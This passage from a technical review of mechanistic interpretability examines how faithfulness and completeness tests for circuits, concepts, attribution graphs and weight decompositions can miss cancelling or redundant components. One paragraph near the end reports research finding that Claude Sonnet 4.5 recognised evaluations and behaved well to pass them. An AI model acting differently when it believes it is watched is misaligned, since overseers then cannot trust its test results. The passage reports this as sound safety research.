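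If a circuit omits both helpful and suppressive components, their effects can cancel. Suppose that five components each add 1 to a model's score and two each subtract 1, giving a total of 3. A circuit of three helpful components also scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful although it omits four of the seven components. Its incompleteness score is 0. Removing one of the circuit's components from both the model and the circuit lowers both scores to 2, and removing two lowers both to 1. Whenever contributions simply add up, the difference between the model and the circuit is the total contribution of the omitted components, whatever *K* is, and here that total is 2 − 2 = 0. The removal test doesn't reveal the omission either, because the omitted components together score 0.

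All these tests treat the omitted parts as a group and never remove any of them separately, so they can miss opposing effects that cancel out. Such cancellation may explain why the 13-head naming circuit matched GPT-2 so closely. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from the 26-head circuit, its lead for the right name rose to 4.07, above the model's 3.56. The 13-head circuit lacks these two heads, as well as the eight backups and three other heads, most of which help the right name.

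In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the removal test failed to detect suppression. Removing the circuit's 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 for symbols and 1.00 for rare strings. Removing every head lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00, so the circuit did almost perfectly on the removal test. But keeping only the 189 heads raised the margin by 0.43 for symbols and 1.29 for rare strings, so some of the unlisted heads must suppress it considerably.

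The results of such tests also depend on the replacement values. Gao and Gao first took these values from the next prompt in their dataset, which for symbols had the same sentences and the right classes but a different pair of labels. With these values, the 79 heads appeared to exceed the intact model's margin by 0.49. After Gao and Gao corrected the mistake, the same heads fell short by 0.28. When they instead used averages over ordinary text, the listed heads did no better than random heads or no heads.

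### Completeness scores for concepts

Researchers have also tried to measure the completeness of a list of concepts, meaning directions in the activations of one layer. In 2020, Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score based on how well the concepts preserve a network's accuracy. It takes three steps:

1. For each input, measure how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction, and set weak values to zero.
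2. Train a small network, *g*, to turn these measurements back into a full set of activations.
3. Run the later layers of the original network on the rebuilt activations and measure the accuracy.

The completeness score is then

(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. The score does not measure the share of concepts found. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs whether an odd number of independent concepts are present. If the list omits just one of them, the others give no information about the answer, and the score is 0.

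A high score does not show that the network uses the concepts, because *g* learns whatever relation helps it produce the right answer. Suppose a network recognises cows by their shape, and grass appears in every cow photo in the dataset and in no others. *g* could learn to use a concept for grass alone to produce activations that the later layers classify as "cow". The score would be 1 even if the network ignored grass.

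Like a faithfulness test, the score can miss redundant features. Yeh and colleagues compare the answers with the correct labels rather than with the original network's answers, so *g* can raise the score by correcting the network's mistakes.

One experiment used concepts to explain a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four concepts, two mostly critical and two mostly favourable, together had a completeness score of 0.97, so they were nearly enough to reproduce the network's accuracy. The network may still have more than four relevant features, since a positive-or-negative answer needs little information.

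Yeh and colleagues also added phrases typical of each concept to the reviews. The average prediction was 0.516 before the additions. It fell to 0.103 with phrases from one critical concept, rose to 0.678 with phrases from one favourable concept, and was 0.498 with random sentences. The phrases clearly influence the network, but adding text changes many activations at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the concept's direction.

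### Tests with a known answer

To measure how many known concepts each discovery method finds, Yeh and colleagues generated images from 15 shapes, each present with a probability of one half. They trained a network to predict 15 labels that depended on only five of the shapes. For example, one label applied if an image contained both shapes 2 and 3 or both shapes 4 and 5. The network was 99.9% accurate, so it must have used information about those five shapes.

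The researchers then used each of several methods to propose five concepts. Participants looked at the ten image patches that best matched each concept and named the shape the patches had in common. ACE, an earlier method, clusters pieces of images.

| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 100% |
| PCA | 3.875 | 78% |
| *k*-means | 3.75 | 75% |
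| ACE, with image patches | 3.0 | 60% |
| ACE, with irregular image segments | 2.75 | 55% |

PCA and *k*-means therefore missed about a quarter of the relevant shapes, even though the researchers had specified how many to look for. The method that found all five shapes trains its concepts to preserve the network's accuracy, so it uses the network's output, which PCA and *k*-means do not use. Some shapes may have been counted as missed because the directions mixed several shapes and were hard for people to name. However, an automatic measure of how well the directions matched the shapes also ranked the new method first and ACE last.

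This test was easy in some respects, because all the shapes were equally common and the correct number of concepts was known. Only eight people assessed each method. The result is evidence that common methods can miss causal features, but it does not measure what share they miss in a language model.

Researchers can also build a network whose parts they know. Gao and Gao set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand to implement their circuit, and showed that these parts are enough to produce the behaviour. The same model could be used to test recall by checking whether a discovery method finds every part. But networks that learn a similar task may not contain the same parts. When Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, the models learned the task under two kinds of training data without developing the gate, which is the signal that makes Qwen start reading the examples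 when a label repeats.

Hand-made circuits are the usual substitute for a known answer in language models, but they contain errors, and Hanna and colleagues found that overlap with them is also a poor guide to whether a new circuit works. One gradient-based method recovers the components of hand-made circuits well, but it failed completely on subject–verb agreement until its circuit had 1,000 connections. This was partly because the method scored the connection from the input to the first MLP layer too low. That connection is essential for the task, but recall gives it the same weight as any other.

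## Accounting for a whole network's computation

When nobody knows a network's true list of causal features, researchers can start from everything the network computes and record what their explanation leaves out. Depending on the method, this remainder is part of the activations, part of the weights, or a loss of guaranteed accuracy. Even a small remainder can contain something important if the output responds strongly to it.

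### When a small remainder limits what is missing

Suppose that an explanation accounts for a part *ĥ* of a layer's activations *h* and leaves a remainder *r* = *h* − *ĥ*. Let *g* be the function by which the later layers turn activations into the score *M*. Along the straight line from *ĥ* to *h*, the score changes at a rate given by its gradient, so

*g*(*h*) − *g*(*ĥ*) = average along the line of (gradient of *g* · *r*)

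If the gradient is never longer than *L* on that line, then

|*g*(*h*) − *g*(*ĥ*)| ≤ *L* × ‖*r*‖

Bounding the missing effect requires both the length of the remainder and *L*, the bound on the output's sensitivity. In the earlier example of a layer with activations (3*a*, 0.5*b*, *n*), an explanation that omits *b* leaves a remainder of length 0.5, which accounts for 2.4% of the variance. The network doubles this coordinate to get a score of 1 or −1, so *L* is 2 and the score can change by at most 1. Omitting *b* changes it by that much, reducing it to zero. If the remainder had a length of 0.1, the score could change by at most 0.2, too little to change its sign.

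*L* is hard to establish for a real network. Gradients measured on sample inputs show only that *L* is at least a certain size, because the network may respond more strongly somewhere between the samples. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each of ten layers can double a disturbance, the bound grows by a factor of 1,024.

The bound also covers only the combined effect of everything omitted. Two missing features that cancel in the activations leave no remainder, even if removing either one would change the answer. A small average remainder also doesn't rule out large errors on rare inputs. With *L* = 5 and an average squared remainder of 0.001, the score could still be wrong by 1 or more on up to 2.5% of inputs.

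### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces the steps from one prompt to one predicted token and includes unexplained activity as separate nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

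The transcoder then replaces the MLP layers. Its predictions are imperfect, so the researchers add an error node for each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each token, at their values for the prompt. With these patterns and the model's normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one node on another is linear, so the graph can show it as a single number.

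With the error nodes included, the graph's model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Without the error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.

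Two scores measure how much of the graph runs through features. To compute them, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting table of direct influences, the influence along paths of any length is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The replacement score is the total influence in *B* of the prompt's tokens on the output. It equals the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token. At each node, the walk picks one of the inputs with a probability equal to that input's share, and it ends when it reaches a token or an error node, since neither has inputs. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more.

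Suppose a path runs from a token through two features to the output, and each of the three steps gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Longer computations therefore tend to have lower replacement scores, even if every step is equally well explained.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over 100 prompts for four cross-layer transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters. Completeness was between 0.89 and 0.90, and replacement between 0.58 and 0.62. Replacement scores can be higher on smaller models, and *Intrinsically Interpretable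 Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports scores above 0.8 on GPT-2.

A transcoder's replacement score depends partly on how many features are active, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that the transcoder has found 60% of the features. Among the transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues tested, the one that left the most variance unexplained (32%) had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features per token (452, compared with 360 or fewer in the others), which gave the graph more paths through features. Each error node combines everything the transcoder missed at one layer and token, so opposing effects can also cancel inside it.

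The error nodes do at least show where an explanation fails. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so a reader could see from the graph that it did not explain why the model refused.

### What attribution graphs leave out without an error node

Freezing attention causes omissions that the scores do not measure. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph shows information flowing from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the option labelled B, but not how it identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes some of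 their graphs essentially useless.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a partial remedy. A head's attention score for a pair of tokens is a product of the activations at the two positions. If each set of activations is a sum of features and an error, the score can be multiplied out into a contribution from every pair:

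score = sum over all *i* and *j* of (feature *i* at one token × feature *j* at the other) + terms with errors

In the multiple-choice example, this showed that the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features at the correct option. It still does not fully explain attention, because the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of other tokens. A token with a score of 5 receives over 99% of a head's attention if the only other token scores 0, but half if the other token also scores 5. The researchers can inspect the other tokens' scores, but do not yet have a way to pick out the important ones automatically.

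Backup mechanisms also complicated their checks. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that other heads otherwise compensate for the intervention, as in the Hydra effect.

Other researchers have tried to make attention easier to trace. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs with attention nodes, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* instead trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. This reduced the number of attention heads in the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is" from more than forty to five.

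Attribution graphs also contain only features that are active on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. When the suppression works, the "can't answer" features are inactive and do not appear in the graph, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. A dormant backup would be absent for the same reason.

Finally, a transcoder can predict activations accurately but compute them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues describe an example where a transcoder with separate layers showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so if the model does contain this loop, the graph doesn't show it. The researchers tested for such differences by disturbing the original model and the graph's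 model in the same way. Their responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graph is therefore more reliable about the next step in a computation than about distant effects.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and a leftover:

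*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each simple matrix reads the activations along one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*. A weight matrix can be split into more of these simple matrices than it has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. Δ is whatever remains of the weights after the simple matrices are subtracted, so the simple matrices and Δ always add up exactly to the network's weights.

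Components can sum exactly to a network's weights without explaining how the network works. For example, any weight matrix *W* can be written as *R* + (*W* − *R*), where *R* is a random matrix. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced this family of methods, warns that components with an exact sum can still be completely unrelated to the network's mechanisms. It therefore also requires the components to be simple and only a few of them to be needed on any one input.

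The methods differ mainly in how they decide which components an input needs. The original method estimates each component's importance from gradients, so it can fail where gradients are a poor measure of importance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) learns each component's importance and tests the result with random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the ablations that do the most damage. It requires the output to stay the same whenever the important components are present, no matter which of the others are partly or wholly removed.

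This is a stricter condition than the usual faithfulness test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. In the earlier example, five components each add 1 to a score and two each subtract 1. A circuit of three helpful components matches the full score of 3, because the effects of the four omitted components cancel out. But removing only the two that subtract raises the score to 5, so this circuit would fail the stricter test.

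Even so, a list that passes can omit one of two redundant components, because the output stays the same without it. The full decomposition still contains both, but the account of what the network used on that input omits one. The search for damaging ablations could also miss some, because it can only sample the possible ablations.

Even a perfect decomposition of a network would not explain what each component does or how the components interact. Suppose two components send −1 and 2 to a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero. Together they produce an output of 1, but separately they would produce 0 and 2, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

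Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found that attention components often span several heads. They also traced how the model chooses possessive pronouns and closes brackets, and manually edited the part of it involved in predicting emotions. These results show that the components are useful, but their model is more than a hundred times smaller than the one Zhuo and colleagues studied.

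### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a written explanation by randomising everything that it says does not matter. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The explanation has to state which components matter and which property of the input each one carries. For every test input, the researchers then

1. replace each listed component's activation with its value on another input that has the same property,
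2. replace every unlisted component's activation with its value on a randomly chosen input, and
3. compare the network's average performance with its original performance.

If the explanation is right, these replacements should make no difference on average. If it omits something important, performance should fall.

The method can detect some of the redundant causes that ordinary ablation misses. Suppose *B* = min(1, *A*₁ + *A*₂), both inputs copy a signal *S*, and *S* is 1 on half of all inputs. If an explanation lists only *A*₁, scrubbing replaces *A*₂ with its value on a random input. When *S* is 1, *B* is still correct. When *S* is 0, the new value of *A*₂ is 1 half the time, which makes *B* 1 when it should be 0. *B* is wrong on a quarter of all inputs, which reveals the omission. But if researchers tested only inputs on which *S* is 1, the replacement would never change *A*₂, and the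 explanation would pass.

Passing the test guarantees only that performance is preserved on average over the sampled inputs. Two components missing from the explanation that always cancel each other out will still cancel if their values come from the same random input. A vague explanation in which every component matters and carries all the information in the input also passes easily, because it leaves nothing to randomise.

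### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of a network into proofs that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but it is rarely practical because the number of inputs grows so quickly. There are about 17 million sequences of four numbers between 0 and 63, and about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

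A shorter proof has to use an explanation to cover many inputs at once. It must assume that anything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Suppose that an answer is right whenever its lead is positive, and that the explained mechanism contributes at least 3 to the lead. If each of ten unexplained terms could lower the lead by 0.5, the worst case is 3 − 5 = −2, so the proof cannot guarantee that the answer is right. If a better explanation shows that five of those terms never lower the lead, the worst case rises to 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is enough for a guarantee.

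Missing some of a network's structure therefore weakens the bound or lengthens the proof, and researchers can measure both effects. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

This method gives the strongest guarantee about performance of those considered here, because it covers every input in the stated set. It does not guarantee a complete list of causes, because a proof can check part of the network by brute force without explaining it, and a proved accuracy of 95% does not establish what happens on the other 5% of inputs. The method also works poorly when there are many small errors with no apparent pattern. These errors may largely cancel in practice, but a proof that cannot show this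 has to add up their worst cases, which compound through the network. Gross and colleagues identify this as a main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

### Circuits with proved guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's over a continuous range of inputs. For image classifiers, the range contains every image that differs from a test image by at most a small amount at each pixel. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network and use verification software to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a stated tolerance. A similar proof can cover a continuous range of replacement values for the components outside the circuit.

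Their experiments show how much sampling can miss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they searched for circuits that matched the network on three images at a time. Only 19% of the circuits they found stayed within the tolerance for all slightly altered versions of those images. On three other datasets, the share was between 9.5% and 46.5%. When they required a proof at each step of the search, every circuit stayed within the tolerance. The proved circuits for MNIST contained 15.8 neurons on average, compared with 12.6 for those found by sampling, which suggests that sampling had led the search to discard some neurons that mattered on the altered images.

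The networks were very small, with 8 to 72 components. A search with proofs took about ten minutes for the 31 neurons of the MNIST network and 50 minutes for the 72 image filters of the largest one. Without proofs, both searches took less than a second.

Hadad and colleagues also define four kinds of minimal circuit. Their example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its six components are 1, where

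*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) mod 2, *v*₆ = 0

The repeated components cancel, so the output is always *x*₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | What breaks the match with the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
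| Cardinally minimal | Same as above, and no matching circuit is smaller | *v*₁ |

The example also shows why proving that a circuit is minimal does not prove that it is complete. Removing any one of the first five components from the full network changes its output on some inputs, so all five are causal. The smallest circuit contains only one of them, a recall of 20%. The circuits {*v*₁} and {*v*₂, *v*₄} both match the network on every input but share no components.

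The method's blocking sets are more useful for finding redundant causes. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks every circuit. If either *A*₁ or *A*₂ is enough for a behaviour, neither is a blocking set alone, but the pair is, so a list of all the smallest blocking sets would include both components. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to find the smallest circuit, and they searched for groups of up to three components, which means up to 4,991 groups for the MNIST network. The theory assumes that a matching circuit still matches when components are added. They prove this only under certain conditions on the replacement values, and networks with components that suppress the answer, like the one in Gao and Gao's study, can violate it under ordinary ablation.

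### How hard the search is

Both the proofs and the search for the smallest circuit are computationally hard. Hadad and colleagues note that verifying this kind of network exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. To find the smallest circuit, they look for the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set, which is an NP-complete problem.

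*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of the circuit search for multilayer perceptrons. It proves that many are intractable, and that some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest searches are tractable. For example, an algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

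These results concern the worst case. A trained network may have enough structure to make the search easier, and solvers often handle large instances of NP-complete problems in practice. But the results mean that faster computers alone are unlikely to make an exhaustive search possible for every network.

### Networks with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are small enough to check by hand, which Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

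If the weight from one unit to another is zero, the first has no direct effect on the second. In an ordinary network, a neuron with 2,000 inputs has a nonzero weight on every one, so a researcher has to decide which contributions are small enough to ignore. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the neuron has about two inputs, and the researcher can easily list all of its direct causes.

The OpenAI researchers then removed as many units as they could while keeping the model good at a particular task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer detected the opening quotation mark and whether it was single or double, and an attention head later copied the type to the end of the string. The few connections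 involved were enough to do the task without the rest of the model, and deleting them made the model fail.

A circuit can pass both tests and still lack a redundant component, but in a sparse model researchers can examine the remaining connections one by one.

Sparsity also makes a model less capable for its size. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A complete account of a sparse model would not necessarily apply to an ordinary model that does the same task. The researchers trained some sparse models to correspond to existing ordinary ones, but describe the results as preliminary.

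## How completeness depends on inputs, units and purpose

In a sparse model, researchers can list every direct cause of a neuron, but the inputs determine which of those causes make a difference. Suppose that a network answers "yes" when the score

*M* = *a* + 2*bd*

is positive, where *a* and *b* are +1 or −1 and *d* is 0 or 1. If *d* is 0 on every test input, changing *b* has no effect, so a list containing only *a* is complete. On inputs where *d* is 1, *b* decides every answer, because 2*b* always outweighs *a*. A researcher could run a million more tests with *d* at 0 and still have no reason to add *b* to the list.

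### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent unclosed bracket. The trained models got this right every time on familiar nesting patterns, almost every time on unfamiliar patterns, and about 75% of the time on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

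The models had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to attend to the correct opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that the second head compares to determine where it attends. They either kept only the leading dimensions, much as PCA does, or replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre.

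With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but its predictions differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. Even with eight dimensions, it did poorly on some strings with 11 or 12 levels, which the original handled well. The leading dimensions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and this is usually enough for familiar strings.

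Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It gave all of the head's attention to the token that already received the most. It matched the original model except on the deepest strings, where it was slightly more accurate because it left out stray attention to other tokens, which causes some of the model's mistakes. A researcher who relied on it would overestimate how well the model generalises.

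The researchers repeated the test with four-layer models trained on Java to predict the next character of code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, but deeper nesting in Java code made no clear difference to agreement. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head that seems to copy repeated text reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages.

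The gap has two possible explanations. The researchers chose the leading dimensions and cluster centres using training data, so a wider sample of inputs might close it. But if the features needed for harder inputs have little variance, a method that ranks dimensions by variance may drop them however wide the sample is. The recurrent networks that needed more components at unfamiliar speeds fit either explanation. Friedman and colleagues studied only small models and simplified only one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

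Later work tested whether interpretable features generalise better to new inputs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind team expected probes built from a few sparse autoencoder entries to generalise better than ordinary probes, but found that they mostly did not.

### Characterising behaviour in full

Lampinen and colleagues hope to expose missing features by fully describing a system's behaviour across varied settings. They acknowledge this may be difficult for natural systems, which have much richer inputs and outputs than the small networks they studied.

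The same difficulty applies to a general language model, because there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts and researchers can test only a sample. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, they can be 95% confident only that it occurs on fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000. It could still occur 300,000 times in a service that handles a billion similar prompts. The estimate also doesn't cover people who try to trigger the behaviour, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

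Varying prompts systematically is more efficient. Suppose researchers pick 20 properties of a prompt, such as whether it contains code, and give each property two settings. There are about a million possible combinations, but eight well-chosen prompts can cover all four combinations of settings for every pair of properties. Any mechanism that needs only one or two of these settings would be active on at least one prompt. A mechanism that depends on a property nobody thought of could remain inactive on all eight.

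Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Nanda and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed this awareness, so 8% may not be the rate outside tests either.

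The proposal is also somewhat circular as a way of showing that a model is safe, because researchers who could characterise its behaviour completely would already know whether it ever behaves dangerously. It is more practical for narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names in fixed templates. For general models, varied inputs are still good at revealing omissions. For example, the tests on other programming languages showed that the simplified models lacked something, without anyone having to know in advance what it was.

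### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can pass the same tests even on a fixed set of inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied small networks whose possible circuits could be enumerated. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The researchers first found 85 circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started instead with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, and both algorithms passed every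 intervention test.

One neuron can have several labels because its activation takes more than two values. A neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if researchers treat 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if they treat only 2 as "on". If each of six neurons allowed three labels, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations, although some would be inconsistent.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

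Some of the circuits in these totals may differ only in components that have no effect. If a circuit works and ten other components make no difference to it, researchers can add any selection of the ten and count 1,024 circuits. These extra components do not explain how two different algorithms could both pass the intervention tests.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Another reply is to make the tests stricter. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity in their experiments, but researchers could require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, with a causal justification for anything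 it omits. A third is that the ambiguity may disappear in large models trained on varied data, though Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who believes this has to show why.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. On this view, an explanation can be right or wrong about a network's internals, and how well it fits the model is a well-defined question. If so, two explanations that predict the same outputs need not be equally good, though researchers would still need a test to tell them apart.

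### Several complete lists

Each of the 85 circuits is sufficient for the behaviour, but a sufficient circuit can still leave out neurons that contribute to it. Once researchers choose neurons as the unit and define what counts as a contribution, there is only one complete set of contributing neurons, whichever circuit they find first. There can be different complete lists when researchers are free to choose the units.

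Suppose a layer stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the network produces two scores, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. One researcher lists the directions for *a* and *b*, while another lists those for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Every direction on either list is causal, and each list accounts for everything in the layer, but the lists have no direction in common. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes create a similar ambiguity by dividing the same activations more or less finely.

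Researchers therefore have to choose a way to divide the activations before they can complete a list, and some divisions are more useful than others. If *a* + *b* measured something dangerous, the first researcher might examine *a* and *b* separately and find nothing wrong with either, despite having a complete list.

### Maps that fit any explanation

Units do not have to be directions. In causal abstraction, the framework behind distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers propose an algorithm and look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They test it in four steps:

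1. Use the map to translate the activations into variables.
2. Replace one variable with its value on another input.
3. Translate the result back into activations.
4. Check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

DAS uses linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, this test no longer distinguishes between explanations. Some map will make any algorithm fit any network perfectly, provided that:

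- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables; and
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, an unrestricted map can work as a lookup table. Since every input produces different activations, the map can pair each input's activations with the values the algorithm would compute for that input, even if the network never computes them. It can also pair each altered set of values with activations that happen to produce the required output.

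Sutter and colleagues found such maps in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a task much like the one with Anna and Tom. They tested an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose the answer. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size, although they had learned nothing. It also fitted, though not always perfectly, the trained versions of the two smallest models, which cannot do the task.

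In the largest model, the flexible map worked almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's success rose roughly in step with the model's ability. This makes the linear result look more informative. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. But the linear map sometimes outperformed the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

The maps worked on new examples that used names from the training data, but failed when all the names were new. Testing on different inputs can therefore expose some false explanations. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise.

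Linear maps can leave a list of features incomplete because they can miss features that a network encodes nonlinearly. Unrestricted maps can represent any feature, so passing the test with one is no evidence that the network uses that feature. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

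### How much detail an explanation needs

Philosophers of science also disagree about how much a complete explanation must include. On the mechanistic view, scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts and activities responsible for it. Critics objected that this view implies every extra detail improves an explanation, even though good explanations often leave details out.

The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan argued in 2020 that only relevant details improve an explanation. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained, such as why one thing happened and not another. A complete explanation would contain all the factors relevant to that contrast and nothing else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also acknowledges that an ideally complete explanation would often be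 very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

A feature that raises the scores of "Anna" and "Tom" equally does not explain why the model chose one name over the other, but it may be essential to explaining why the model predicted a name rather than a verb.

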